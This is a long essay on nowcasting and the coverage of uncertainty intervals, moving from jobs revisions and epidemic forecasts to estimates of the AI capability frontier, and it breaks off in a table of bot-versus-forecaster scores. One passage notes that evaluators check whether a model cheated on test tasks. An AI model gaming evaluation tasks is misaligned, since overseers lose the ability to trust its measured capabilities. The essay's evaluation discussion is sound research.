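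The 14% share somewhat understates how weak the original model was. Early in 2025, the BLS recalculated the forecasts for April to October 2024 using current survey data, which reduced the eventual revision by about 200,000 jobs. Without that change, the revision would have been around 1.06 million, and the model would have accounted for roughly 30% of it.

The Great Recession is a better example of what happens when a model assumes the wrong kind of change. Decker finds that the birth-death model accounted for an average of 82% of the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012. Before 2011, its forecasts could extend 21 months past the newest data, so they still reflected the pre-recession economy well after the recession began. The BLS then started updating the model every quarter.

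Since the release of the January 2026 figures, it has also routinely included the current month's growth among surveyed businesses. The preliminary revision for March 2026 is only 79,000 jobs. This is encouraging, but it is one year's result, and the total is small partly because an increase of 99,000 government jobs offset some of a cut of 178,000 private jobs. Decker warns that the new method may amplify monthly noise in the survey, which is also the drawback of a shorter averaging window.

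The BLS uses the annual count to correct the March level, then spreads the correction over the previous eleven months as if the error had grown steadily. Decker quotes a BLS researcher who called this assumption "almost certainly wrong". If the survey began overstating growth suddenly in the autumn, the revised monthly figures would still show the error building gradually.

### Models that let the value or its speed change

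A latent random walk model treats the true value as a hidden quantity that moves by a random step each day, rather than as a fixed level. It assumes that the steps are independent, equally likely to go up or down, and constant in typical size. The typical step size determines how much weight the newest reading gets.

Suppose an analyst applies this model to the quantity that rises 1 point a day, and assumes steps with a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimate lags by 4.5 points, the same as the ten-day average. Because the model allows for movement, its interval is ±4.2 points instead of ±3.1, and coverage is 41% instead of 19%. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 2 points, the lag falls to 2 points, the interval widens to ±5.6, and coverage reaches 95%. The model is still wrong, since the quantity rises steadily, but it now allows for enough movement to cover the error. An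 analyst who estimated the step size from a quiet period would have chosen a much smaller value.

Hawryluk and colleagues nowcast Brazilian deaths with a more general method, a Gaussian process, which specifies how strongly the values on any two dates are correlated. In their basic version, the correlation between dates d weeks apart is e^(−d²/2ρ²), so it is 0.61 at ρ weeks and 0.14 at 2ρ weeks. They found it hard to estimate both ρ and the overall amount of variation from the data, so they suggest fixing ρ at the longest reporting delay. A more elaborate version adds together two components, one that captures short-term changes and a slowly varying one that carries the trend into the weeks with missing reports. Both versions need an assumption about how quickly the curve can bend.

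Another option is to let the growth rate follow a random walk. The model then projects the latest estimated growth rate forward but allows it to drift. This drift matters most in long projections. If the level follows a random walk, doubling the length of the projection increases the standard deviation of the level's future movement by a factor of about 1.4. The same doubling increases the error from a misestimated constant slope by a factor of 2, and the effect of a drifting slope by a factor of about 2.8.

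For the variant that had a 1% share 15 days ago and a doubling time of 3.2 days, the constant-growth model gave an interval of 11% to 35% for today's share. If the daily growth rate in log-odds can instead change each day by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.01, the rate typically drifts by about 18% of its initial value over 15 days, and the interval widens to 9% to 42%. The extra width comes almost entirely from the assumed 0.01, because the missing two weeks contain no data to test it. Projections of AI progress depend on a similar choice between constant and changing growth.

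Model averaging combines several models instead of relying on one. If each model gives a prediction with its own variance, then

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their predictions.

The ten-day average and the straight line can be combined with equal weight. On average, their estimates differ by 4.5 points. The variance within the models averages 5.6 and the variance between them is 5.1, which together give an interval of about ±6.4 points. The combined estimate is still 2.25 points too low, but the interval now accounts for the disagreement between the models.

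Averaging assumes that at least one candidate model is roughly right and that the weights are sensible. The usual Bayesian weights favour models that explain past data well, so a long quiet period can give nearly all the weight to a model that assumes little change. Models can also share a mistake. Averaging Draper's ten oil models would widen the interval where they disagreed, but would not account for an event that all ten left out.

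### Are the honest intervals too wide to use?

A sceptic could reply that flexible models just replace a precise wrong answer with a vague one. Chatfield accepts that realistic 95% intervals can be so wide that they show little beyond how uncertain the future is. We can use the running example to compare the consequences of each kind of answer.

| Method | Typical error | 95% interval | Coverage |
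|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day average | 4.8 | ±3.1 | 19% |
| Four-day average | 2.9 | ±4.9 | 91% |
| Straight line over ten days | 2.9 | ±5.8 | 95% |
| Random walk, 1-point steps | 4.8 | ±4.2 | 41% |
| Random walk, 2-point steps | 3.0 | ±5.6 | 95% |

The random walk with 2-point steps has a typical error more than a third smaller than the ten-day average's, and its interval is less than twice as wide. The objection is wrong in this case because the flexible model improves the estimate as well as the interval. The objection is right about quiet periods, because if the quantity were not moving at all, the ten-day average's ±3.1 points would give 95% coverage and the random walk's ±5.6 would be needlessly wide. Whether the extra width is acceptable depends on how likely a fast change is and how much damage missing one would do.

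Some forecasters would rather lower the stated probability. The economist Clive Granger suggested publishing 50% intervals, which are about a third as wide as 95% intervals and less sensitive to rare extreme errors. Chatfield doesn't want half of all outcomes to fall outside the interval, so he prefers 90% or perhaps 80%, with an explicit warning that the calculation assumes the future will be like the past. Lowering the probability makes an interval easier to use but does not correct a lag. An 80% interval around the ten-day average would contain today's value only 6% of the time.

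The objection is strongest when the change comes after the newest reading. No model can detect such a change, so a wider interval only reflects the analyst's guess about how large it might be. Newer data can improve both accuracy and precision. In the example where the slope tripled ten days ago and readings took ten days to arrive, the straight-line projection was 20 points too low, with an interval of ±16. If readings took five days to arrive instead, the last five readings would show the faster rise. The error would fall to 6 points, the interval would narrow to ±11, and coverage would rise from 31% to 80%.

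## How often intervals hold when things change fast

Forecasters usually publish coverage as a single average over all their intervals. A hospital that relies on an estimate during a surge needs to know how often the intervals hold during surges. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, the share of intervals that hold when some condition is met, such as rising case numbers. In most published records from epidemics, coverage during surges is much lower than the average.

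### How 95% can hide 50%

Suppose an agency publishes a weekly estimate with a 95% interval for 100 weeks.

| Weeks | Number | Intervals that held | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 92 | 91 | 99% |
| Fast change | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 95 | 95% |

The interval's average coverage exactly matches its stated level, but in the eight fast-changing weeks, when people most needed it, the interval contained the true value only about half the time. A constant-width interval produces this pattern if the typical error is nearly four times as large in the fast weeks as in the quiet ones.

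If a method's intervals have 50% coverage in fast weeks, its average coverage can reach 95% only if those weeks make up at most a tenth of the record. If a third of the weeks were fast, the same method's average would drop to 83% at best. Averages from different periods are therefore hard to compare, because one period may have had more fast weeks.

The eight fast weeks might also all belong to one wave, in which case one wrong growth rate could cause all four misses.

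### Forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza

The largest records are of forecasts rather than nowcasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases, made one to four weeks ahead. Research teams submitted them between July 2020 and December 2021 to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which worked with the CDC.

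During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained less than 50% of later case counts. In November 2020, this happened even in the one-week-ahead forecasts from the Hub's ensemble, which took the median of the teams' forecasts and was generally the most reliable. After repeated failures, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, most locations' later counts fell outside the ensemble's interval at every forecast horizon.

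Coverage was best between waves. Teams generally predicted too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble often indicated a possible or probable increase, but a slower one than occurred.

About 97% of the 9.7 million forecasts were for individual counties, and all the forecasts cover the same few national waves. They leave little doubt that the intervals failed in those waves, but they are much weaker evidence of how often intervals will fail in future waves.

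The CDC also runs FluSight, a forecasting challenge for influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of weekly hospital admissions with the numbers hospitals later reported. The table gives the coverage of the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals across the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico.

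| Season | Weeks ahead | Average coverage | Worst week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1 | 89% | 75% |
| 2021–22 | 4 | 83% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 1 | 86% | 29% |
| 2022–23 | 4 | 78% | 15% |

The one-week averages are only three points apart, but the worst weeks differ by 46 points. In autumn 2022, admissions rose steeply to a peak of 26,600 a week in early December. One-week coverage fell to its low of 29% in late November, when the intervals missed in about 37 of the 52 places at once. Independent errors would almost never cause so many misses, so the forecasts must have shared a mistake about how fast the epidemic was growing.

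In 20 of that season's 31 weeks, the one-week intervals contained the actual count in at least 90% of places. The season's average was 86%, so coverage in the other 11 weeks must have averaged between 60% and 78%. Data revisions probably explain little of this lower coverage, because 83% of them changed a place's weekly count by fewer than 10 admissions.

Only one model, labeled "humanjudgment", kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. It did not meet the criteria for the full-season evaluation, and one success among many entrants in a single wave could be luck. Human judgment can also fail, as when epidemiologists estimating Brazil's COVID-19 deaths gave intervals that were far too narrow.

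A smaller European study, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021), also found that most of the models' intervals were too narrow. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues registered their evaluation rules before the first forecasts came in. Thirteen teams then made forecasts for ten weeks from October 2020, as the second wave began. For German cases, the median ensemble's 95% interval contained the observed count in 9 of 10 forecasts made one week ahead and 7 of 9 made two weeks ahead, while one team's interval did so in only 2 of 10 and 2 of 9. Ten weeks are enough to reveal a failure as large as that team's, but too few to distinguish 90% coverage from 95%.

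### Eight German nowcasts and the very late reports

Nowcasts of counts have an advantage over these forecasts because part of each recent count has already arrived, so the growth-phase figures for case forecasts do not apply directly to them. The preregistered comparison by Wolffram and colleagues is a better guide. Each day, its eight methods estimated Germany's hospitalisation figure for that day and each of the previous 28.

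Most of the methods reduced the error of the uncorrected figures by roughly 80%. A model built at the Technical University of Ilmenau had the best national results, reducing the error by about 90%. The intervals were less successful. The Ilmenau model's coverage was close to the nominal rate for most dates but somewhat lower for the latest ten days. A simple model from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology did well for the latest few days. The other six methods' intervals were too narrow throughout.

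Coverage was usually worse for older dates, even though more of their data had arrived. For dates 28 days back, some models' intervals contained only a few of the final values. Most teams had assumed a maximum delay of around 40 days, but reports were still arriving after 70 days.

Suppose a count will eventually reach 1,000, but a method ignores the slowest 5% of reports and so estimates 950. On the first day, its interval might be 950 ± 150, which contains 1,000. Four weeks later, most reports are in and the interval has shrunk to 950 ± 10. The estimate is still 50 too low, but the interval no longer contains 1,000.

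A wrong maximum delay causes this failure in quiet periods too. Sudden changes caused other failures. In mid-November 2021, COVID-19 patients overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony and a smaller share of hospitalisations was reported promptly, so most nowcasts for the state were too low. The researchers posted a warning about the problem on their website. After the Easter weekend of 2022, slow reporting again made the national nowcasts too low.

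The Ilmenau model, which had the best average record, estimated hospitalisations from confirmed cases and assumed that the proportion of cases needing hospital care stayed roughly constant. Omicron was milder than Delta, so the model's nowcasts became too high as Omicron took over in January 2022. The other models did not use case numbers and showed no such bias.

### A false jump in a variant's share

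Nowcasts of variant shares are closer to forecasts because few or no sequences are available for the latest week or two. The US Variant Nowcast Hub compares these nowcasts with a baseline that pools sequences from the whole country, fits growth curves to the last 50 days of data, and gives every state the same estimate. MacArthur and colleagues evaluated submissions from October 2024 to June 2025. Outside California, none of the three submitted models had more accurate central estimates than the baseline, though one tied with it. Two models from California's health department did 1–2% better than the baseline in their own state, probably because they had more data and got it sooner.

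Pooling probably worked well because sequencing had become sparse. Idaho, Maine and Nebraska each contributed only one sequence in more than nine months. But pooling helps little when the newest data are misleading nationally. The sequences available on 19 February 2025 from outside California showed clade 25A, a branch of the virus's family tree, jumping from under 25% to 50% in the latest week with data. Once later sequences were added, the data showed a much more gradual rise.

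MacArthur and colleagues examined that day's nowcasts for California, Illinois and Minnesota. On most dates, the observed share of 25A was below the baseline's 90% interval. A model that let growth differ between states but shared information among them did better. In California, the latest week with data contained just one sequence, from another clade, so the main variants' shares seemed to collapse. Models generally performed worst early in 25A's rise and improved as it became common. Their errors had no consistent direction.

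Coverage during the rise of 25A was lower in California than in the other two states, but this does not prove that California's nowcasts were worse, because coverage also depends on the number of samples. The Hub tests each nowcast by using it to predict the variant's share among the samples later sequenced. If there is only one sample, the interval can run from 0% to 100%, so it will contain the observed share however poor the nowcast is.

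Good coverage in a state with few sequences may mean only that the sample was too small to detect the nowcast's error. Suppose a nowcast puts a variant at 40% when its true share is 25%. With 10 sequences, the 90% interval for the number of variant sequences is 2 to 7, and the observed number falls inside it about 76% of the time. With 200 sequences, the observed number almost never falls inside the interval.

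MacArthur and colleagues report that the baseline's performance has since declined, perhaps because it is too sensitive to outliers in the national data.

### Which later value counts as true

Coverage depends on which later data the evaluator treats as the truth. When Wolffram and colleagues replaced their fixed cut-off date with a rule that counted only hospitalisations reported within 40 days, coverage rose and the Ilmenau model no longer ranked first.

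*Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025) also used the 40-day rule, on nowcasts from February to April 2022. Most individual models' intervals were still much too narrow, so very long delays explain only part of the problem.

The 40-day rule treats all dates equally, but it also makes the test easier by excluding the late reports that most teams had overlooked. Whether those reports matter depends on how the nowcast is used. Someone admitted months after a positive test may be in hospital for another reason, and adds little to the current pressure on hospitals. But a nowcast that missed these admissions would have misled anyone who read it as an estimate of the eventual official total.

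Redefining the categories can make a correct nowcast look wrong. Suppose a nowcast correctly puts clade 24D at 30%, and virologists later reclassify half of those viruses as the new clade 25B. The updated data then show 24D at 15%, so the nowcast looks 15 points too high.

The Variant Nowcast Hub avoids this problem by waiting 90 days for late sequences and then classifying them all with the family tree that was in use on the nowcast date. This is fair to the modellers, but it does not test whether a nowcast would have revealed a variant that had no name yet. The Hub added clade 25A to its list only on 5 February 2025, two weeks before the false jump.

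Case counts can also change meaning without being revised later. In November 2020, Germany's public health institute warned that one week's cases were only partly comparable with those of earlier weeks because testing had changed. In the United States, the definition of a reported case varied between states and over time. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weeks whose counts had later been revised, and got essentially the same results. Ordinary revisions therefore probably don't explain the low coverage, but this check cannot detect a change in testing that never led to a revision.

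### Intervals built from past errors

The two German models with the best-calibrated intervals calculated them from the errors of their own earlier nowcasts. Most other teams derived their intervals from a statistical model's assumptions. Past errors also reflect mistakes in those assumptions and reporting disruptions that the model leaves out, if similar problems occurred in the period the errors come from.

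Johnson and colleagues turned the Karlsruhe model into a general method. It reruns the nowcast for many past dates, using only the reports available on each date, and compares the results with the final values. It then measures the spread of the errors separately for the latest day, the day before, and so on, and applies that spread to today's nowcast. On the German data, with 60 reruns for each nowcast, the 95% intervals covered 96% of the final values and the 50% intervals covered 55%. In a comparison across age groups, halving the amount of past data reduced the 95% intervals' coverage to 90%, while doubling it raised coverage to 98%.

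These results use the 40-day rule, so they are not directly comparable with the original scores. Johnson and colleagues also found a programming error in the original Karlsruhe code that affected the width of its intervals. Their version scored 12% better nationally on a combined measure of accuracy and interval width.

An existing nowcast can also be corrected from the outside. Amaral and colleagues left the reports already received unchanged and rescaled only the predicted additions:

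new limit = reports so far + φ × (old limit − reports so far).

If 600 reports are in and the upper limit is 1,000, a φ of 1.3 raises the limit to 1,120. For each limit, the team used the φ that would have given the best scores on recent nowcasts. Coverage improved for almost every model.

Both methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones. In the 100-week example, an analyst who had collected errors only in quiet weeks could set an interval that held exactly 95% of the time in such weeks. If errors then became nearly four times as large, the same interval would hold only about 40% of the time.

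Forecasters also can't measure a nowcast's error until the late reports arrive. Under the 40-day rule, the newest errors available are 40 days old. Amaral and colleagues partly solved this by using the ensemble's latest estimates as a provisional truth for recent dates, which improved the results for almost all models. But if all the models in the ensemble share a bias, the provisional truth has it too.

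### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction gives error-based intervals a formal guarantee. Suppose an analyst takes 99 past errors, ignores their signs, and uses the 95th smallest as the half-width of the next interval. If the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100, it has a 5% chance of exceeding the half-width. The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When a quantity starts to change faster, the newest errors tend to be the largest, so the guarantee fails.

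Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the interval after every hit or miss. Let α be the intended miss rate, 5% for a 95% interval, and let α_t be the rate used to set the interval at time t. That interval's half-width is the value that a fraction 1 − α_t of past errors did not exceed. Once the outcome is known, the method updates the rate:

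α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the size of the step. A miss lowers the rate and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With a 5% target, a miss then lowers the rate by 0.475 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.025, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

Over T intervals, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

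(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting rate. This bound holds however the data behave, and no model has to be correct. With α₁ = 5% and γ = 0.005, it equals 191/T. The method therefore needs 3,820 intervals, or more than ten years of daily nowcasts, before the bound ensures coverage within 5 points of the target. Coverage usually gets close much sooner, but the guarantee does not promise it.

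The guarantee also doesn't restrict when the misses occur. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee because it applies only on average over the stream of data. In principle, a forecaster could meet a 95% target by issuing an interval that contains every possible value 19 times out of 20 and an empty interval the other time.

At the start of a surge, the first interval reflects only what happened before it. Suppose errors suddenly become nearly four times as large, as in the 100-week example, and the first five intervals all miss. The rate α_t falls from 5% to about 2.6%, which widens the interval. But because the interval is still based on the old errors, its coverage rises only from 40% to about 44%. After 11 consecutive misses, which would take nearly three months with weekly data, α_t drops below zero and the interval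 becomes infinite.

A larger step lets the method adapt faster but makes the intervals unstable. With γ = 0.05, two consecutive misses are enough to make the interval infinite, and with daily data it stays infinite for about 18 days. An infinite interval always counts as a hit, so the method can meet its long-run target even if its intervals are useless during a crisis.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage stayed close to the target for all 12 stocks, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed rate failed badly. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, about two years. Ten consecutive misses at the start of a crisis would lower such an average by only about 2 points.

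The share-price test also had the advantage that the outcome was known the next day. Under the German 40-day rule, however, a forecaster issues 40 daily nowcasts before learning whether the first interval held. A variant with Omicron's estimated doubling time of 3.2 days goes from 1% to 90% in about 31 days, so it would have almost taken over before the method could make its first correction.

*Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulated an abrupt change. Standard conformal intervals recovered slowly, while adaptive ones regained their coverage mainly by becoming wider everywhere. A version that gave more weight to similar past situations recovered with much narrower intervals. This could help nowcasters who have data from earlier surges, but not when a new surge is unlike any in the record.

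Holding long-run coverage too close to its target can also make individual intervals worse. Even if a forecaster knew the exact probabilities, chance would typically move the coverage of 400 independent 95% intervals about 1.1 percentage points away from 95%. This variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of intervals. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that a method can keep its long-run coverage within a margin that shrinks at this rate without losing accuracy at individual moments, at least in order of magnitude. If the margin must shrink faster, the method has to keep departing from the correct interval to offset earlier chance deviations in coverage. The fixed-step method of Gibbs and Candès guarantees a margin that shrinks faster, so its coverage keeps fluctuating from one moment to the next even when the data are stable.

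### Overconfident or unpredictable?

A forecaster can issue wider intervals when a quantity is hard to predict, so unpredictability does not justify low coverage. Coverage in a selected group of weeks also depends on how the evaluator chose those weeks, so low coverage there does not always prove overconfidence.

Suppose a forecaster's 95% intervals are perfectly calibrated, with half of the misses above the interval and half below. The count then exceeds the upper limit in 2.5% of weeks. If an evaluator looks only at the 5% of weeks in which the count most exceeded the forecast, those misses make up half of the group, so coverage is 50% even though the intervals are calibrated.

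*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted, rather than by what happened, and comparing the forecasts in each group with their average outcome.

Some of the low coverage in rising weeks, the most striking COVID-19 result, could come from how the weeks were selected. Lopez and colleagues classified each forecast week as rising, peaking, falling or low using an estimate of the virus's reproduction number in that week, which forecasters could not have known in advance.

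Selection cannot fully explain the low coverage, because coverage was also poor over the whole period. Only one team's 95% intervals reached 90% coverage at every geographic scale, and some teams' coverage was as low as 23%. No team's 50% intervals had coverage above 36%. Growth phases also lasted for weeks, so forecasters had reason to expect further change after the first reports of rising cases.

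The score of the Hub's own baseline is further evidence of overconfidence. The baseline predicted that cases would stay at their latest level, with intervals based on how much cases had changed in the past. This central forecast was bound to be wrong during a surge, but the baseline still outscored most teams in both rising and falling phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals.

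Some of the error was probably unavoidable with the data available, because few reliable signals of an epidemic's course come before case counts. Deaths follow cases, so forecasters could use recent cases to predict deaths, and the ensemble's intervals for deaths had better coverage. The one team whose case intervals held in every phase stopped submitting in June 2021, so nobody knows whether its intervals would have held during Delta or Omicron.

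A fairer test would group weeks by something the forecaster could see when issuing the interval, such as the growth rate in the latest data. If coverage is only 50% in weeks when the data already showed fast growth, the intervals are too narrow for those conditions. In the first week of a surge, however, the data don't yet show fast growth. If surges begin in fewer than one in twenty of the weeks that look like this, perfectly calibrated 95% intervals could miss the start of every surge.

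## What an AI capability estimate refers to

To check whether an interval contained the true value, an evaluator has to know which quantity it described, and this is often unclear for AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a benchmark of real freelance projects. Readers can take that as a result for one model run in one particular way, or as a measure of what AI can do now. The result for that model stays true, but a statement about what AI can do now may already be out of date when it is published.

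### Four quantities behind one score

A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out what the model can do. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date. People use a single score to estimate any of four target quantities.

| Target quantity | How it changes |
|---|---|
| A fixed model with fixed elicitation | It stays the same |
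| The same model with the best elicitation found so far | It rises when somebody finds a better method |
| The frontier of released models | It jumps when a company releases a better model |
| The frontier including unreleased models | It jumps earlier, when a company has a better model working internally |

A released model's weights, the numbers that training produced, do not change, so a score for fixed weights and fixed elicitation is not a nowcast. It needs an ordinary interval for sampling error but no correction for the passage of time. Testers do need to record the exact version, because companies put new models behind old product names.

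Estimates of a fixed quantity can still change as evidence improves. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its time horizons, although the models were the same as before. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. The model did not change over the next three months, but by May METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests, run after the model's release, had shown that the model could not do research in key fields.

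### Better elicitation of an old model

A simple change of prompt can show that a model is more capable than its first scores suggest. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of OpenAI's models solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score to 78.7%. The first figure was correct for the original prompt but far too low as an estimate of what the model could do.

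Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed many techniques for improving models after their initial training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The review probably overstates the typical gain, because researchers rarely publish techniques that fail. Developers also now train models to reason step by step, so adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for this helps much less than it did.

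Testers today still have many choices to make. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation first tries a new model on a small set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Keeping the two sets separate prevents METR from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that determine the score. But METR usually has weeks for this work, while users may spend many months finding better ways to run the same model.

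AI companies may also run their models with more compute than outsiders can pay for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who puts the difference at something like 10,000 times as much compute. That is a loose figure from a social media post, but even a much smaller difference could make an outside score underestimate what the developer can do with its own model.

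### How far the comparison with epidemics holds

A claim about what AI can do now is a nowcast of the frontier, and it resembles a nowcast of an epidemic. The systems already exist, but evidence about them arrives late, and the delay matters more when progress is fast. The data are also right truncated, because the newest models, which tend to be the most capable, are the least likely to have published scores.

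An epidemic count is a sum, so missing 2% of infections makes it 2% too low. But the frontier is a maximum. If one model in fifty is missing and it happens to be the best, the error is the whole gap between that model and the runner-up. In Anthropic's table of freelance results, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, while Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Testing only the first two would have put the frontier at about half of Fable 5.2's score.

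An evaluator also cannot scale up a partial count, because the best model's score cannot be inferred from the scores of half of all models. The evaluator has to extrapolate from older models, as the CDC extrapolates variant shares from earlier data. The AI trend is less smooth than an epidemic's because a handful of companies move the frontier in steps, while an epidemic curve averages over thousands of infections.

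Unlike the delay in reporting infections, the delay in releasing an AI model can be chosen to suit a business plan. The company also decides who gets access. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The released frontier in cybersecurity therefore depends on whether "released" includes models available only to approved organisations.

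Nowcasts of AI capability differ most from nowcasts of hospital patients in how well they can be checked afterwards. Late hospital reports eventually show roughly how many patients there were, but a company may never release an internal model or publish its scores, which leaves outsiders with no later value to compare with their estimate. If the estimate is of the frontier including unreleased models, nobody can calculate how often its intervals contained the true value unless companies disclose what they had on past dates.

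*My picture of the present in AI* is a rare explicit nowcast of the state of AI. It began as part of a set of predictions and became a separate post when the section about the present grew too long. It estimates that AI made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast when the post was written. It attributes the speedup to better tools and more experienced users as well as more capable models. After the post appeared, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and a note at the top of the post points readers to revised views elsewhere.

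### From the end of training to a published score

Developers usually use and test a new model internally before releasing it, and outside testers may need weeks or months more to publish a score. According to Anthropic's launch page, the models released on 9 November 2026 had already helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. They had also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, turning it into a form that a computer can check. The models had these abilities before 9 November, but outsiders could not have tested for them.

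METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should need only about a day, but the software often breaks, and people have to check whether the model cheated or ran out of budget. METR also has too few staff to test everything. When it updated its results page on 8 May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon and warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

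The delay between a model's release and its published estimate varies a lot, even at the same organisation. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about two months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR published GPT-5.2's time horizon on 4 February, about two months after the model's release, and Opus 4.6's on 20 February, less than three weeks after its release. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long, so anyone who used GPT-5.2's new score as a measure of the frontier was off by a factor of two within weeks.

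Reports about risk can take longer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

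The delay mattered more because the July estimate was close to an important threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report described the acceleration of Anthropic's research as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A small error, or a few weeks of further progress, could have put the true figure above 2.

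### What a delay costs

If the frontier's time horizon doubles every D days, an estimate that is d days old understates the current value by a factor of 2^(d/D). METR originally estimated the doubling time at about seven months, and later at 131 days.

| Age of the estimate | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 60 days | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 1.6 | 1.3 |
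| 113 days | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 180 days | 2.6 | 1.8 |

If the best model had a time horizon of 10 hours 90 days ago, today's best would have a time horizon of about 16 hours with the faster doubling and 13 hours with the slower one. An evaluator can correct for the delay, but the corrected estimate will differ by about 20% depending on which growth rate they choose.

The age to use in this calculation depends on the target quantity. Suppose a company's staff use a new model for 60 days before its release, and an outside tester publishes a score 60 days after the release. As an estimate of the released frontier, the score is 60 days old and, at the faster doubling rate, too low by a factor of about 1.4. As an estimate of the frontier including unreleased models, it is 120 days old and too low by a factor of about 1.9 at the same rate.

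The formula assumes smooth growth. If the frontier instead doubles in a single jump every 131 days, a 90-day-old estimate is either still correct or too low by a factor of 2. The chance that a jump has happened since the estimate is 90/131, or 69%. Multiplying the estimate by 1.6 accounts for the average number of doublings, but the correct multiplier on any given day is either 1 or 2. An interval for the current frontier therefore has to include both the original estimate and twice its value.

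### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The freelance benchmark shows how quickly a score can go out of date. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects in fields such as product design, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours.

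An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Human graders then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional. Graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, according to Mazeika and colleagues, who keep 230 projects private for scoring so that developers cannot train their models on them.

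In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about 6 projects. About a year later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 95 projects. With 230 projects, the 95% interval around the newer score would be about ±6 points, so sampling error cannot explain the 39-point increase.

If the log-odds had risen linearly between the two dates, the score would now be rising by about 6 points a month. A one-month delay would then cause an error as large as the sampling error, and after three months the frontier would be at about 60%. The actual rise was probably much less steady, since two other leading models still scored about 21% when Anthropic published Fable 5.2's score.

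Some of the 39-point increase may also come from better tools and larger budgets rather than better models. The benchmark does not prescribe an agent's software or working environment, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. The two scores are therefore a reasonable guide to how the best available systems have changed, but they give little indication of how much of the change came from the model weights.

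### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest in which a team of AI bots and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

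| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
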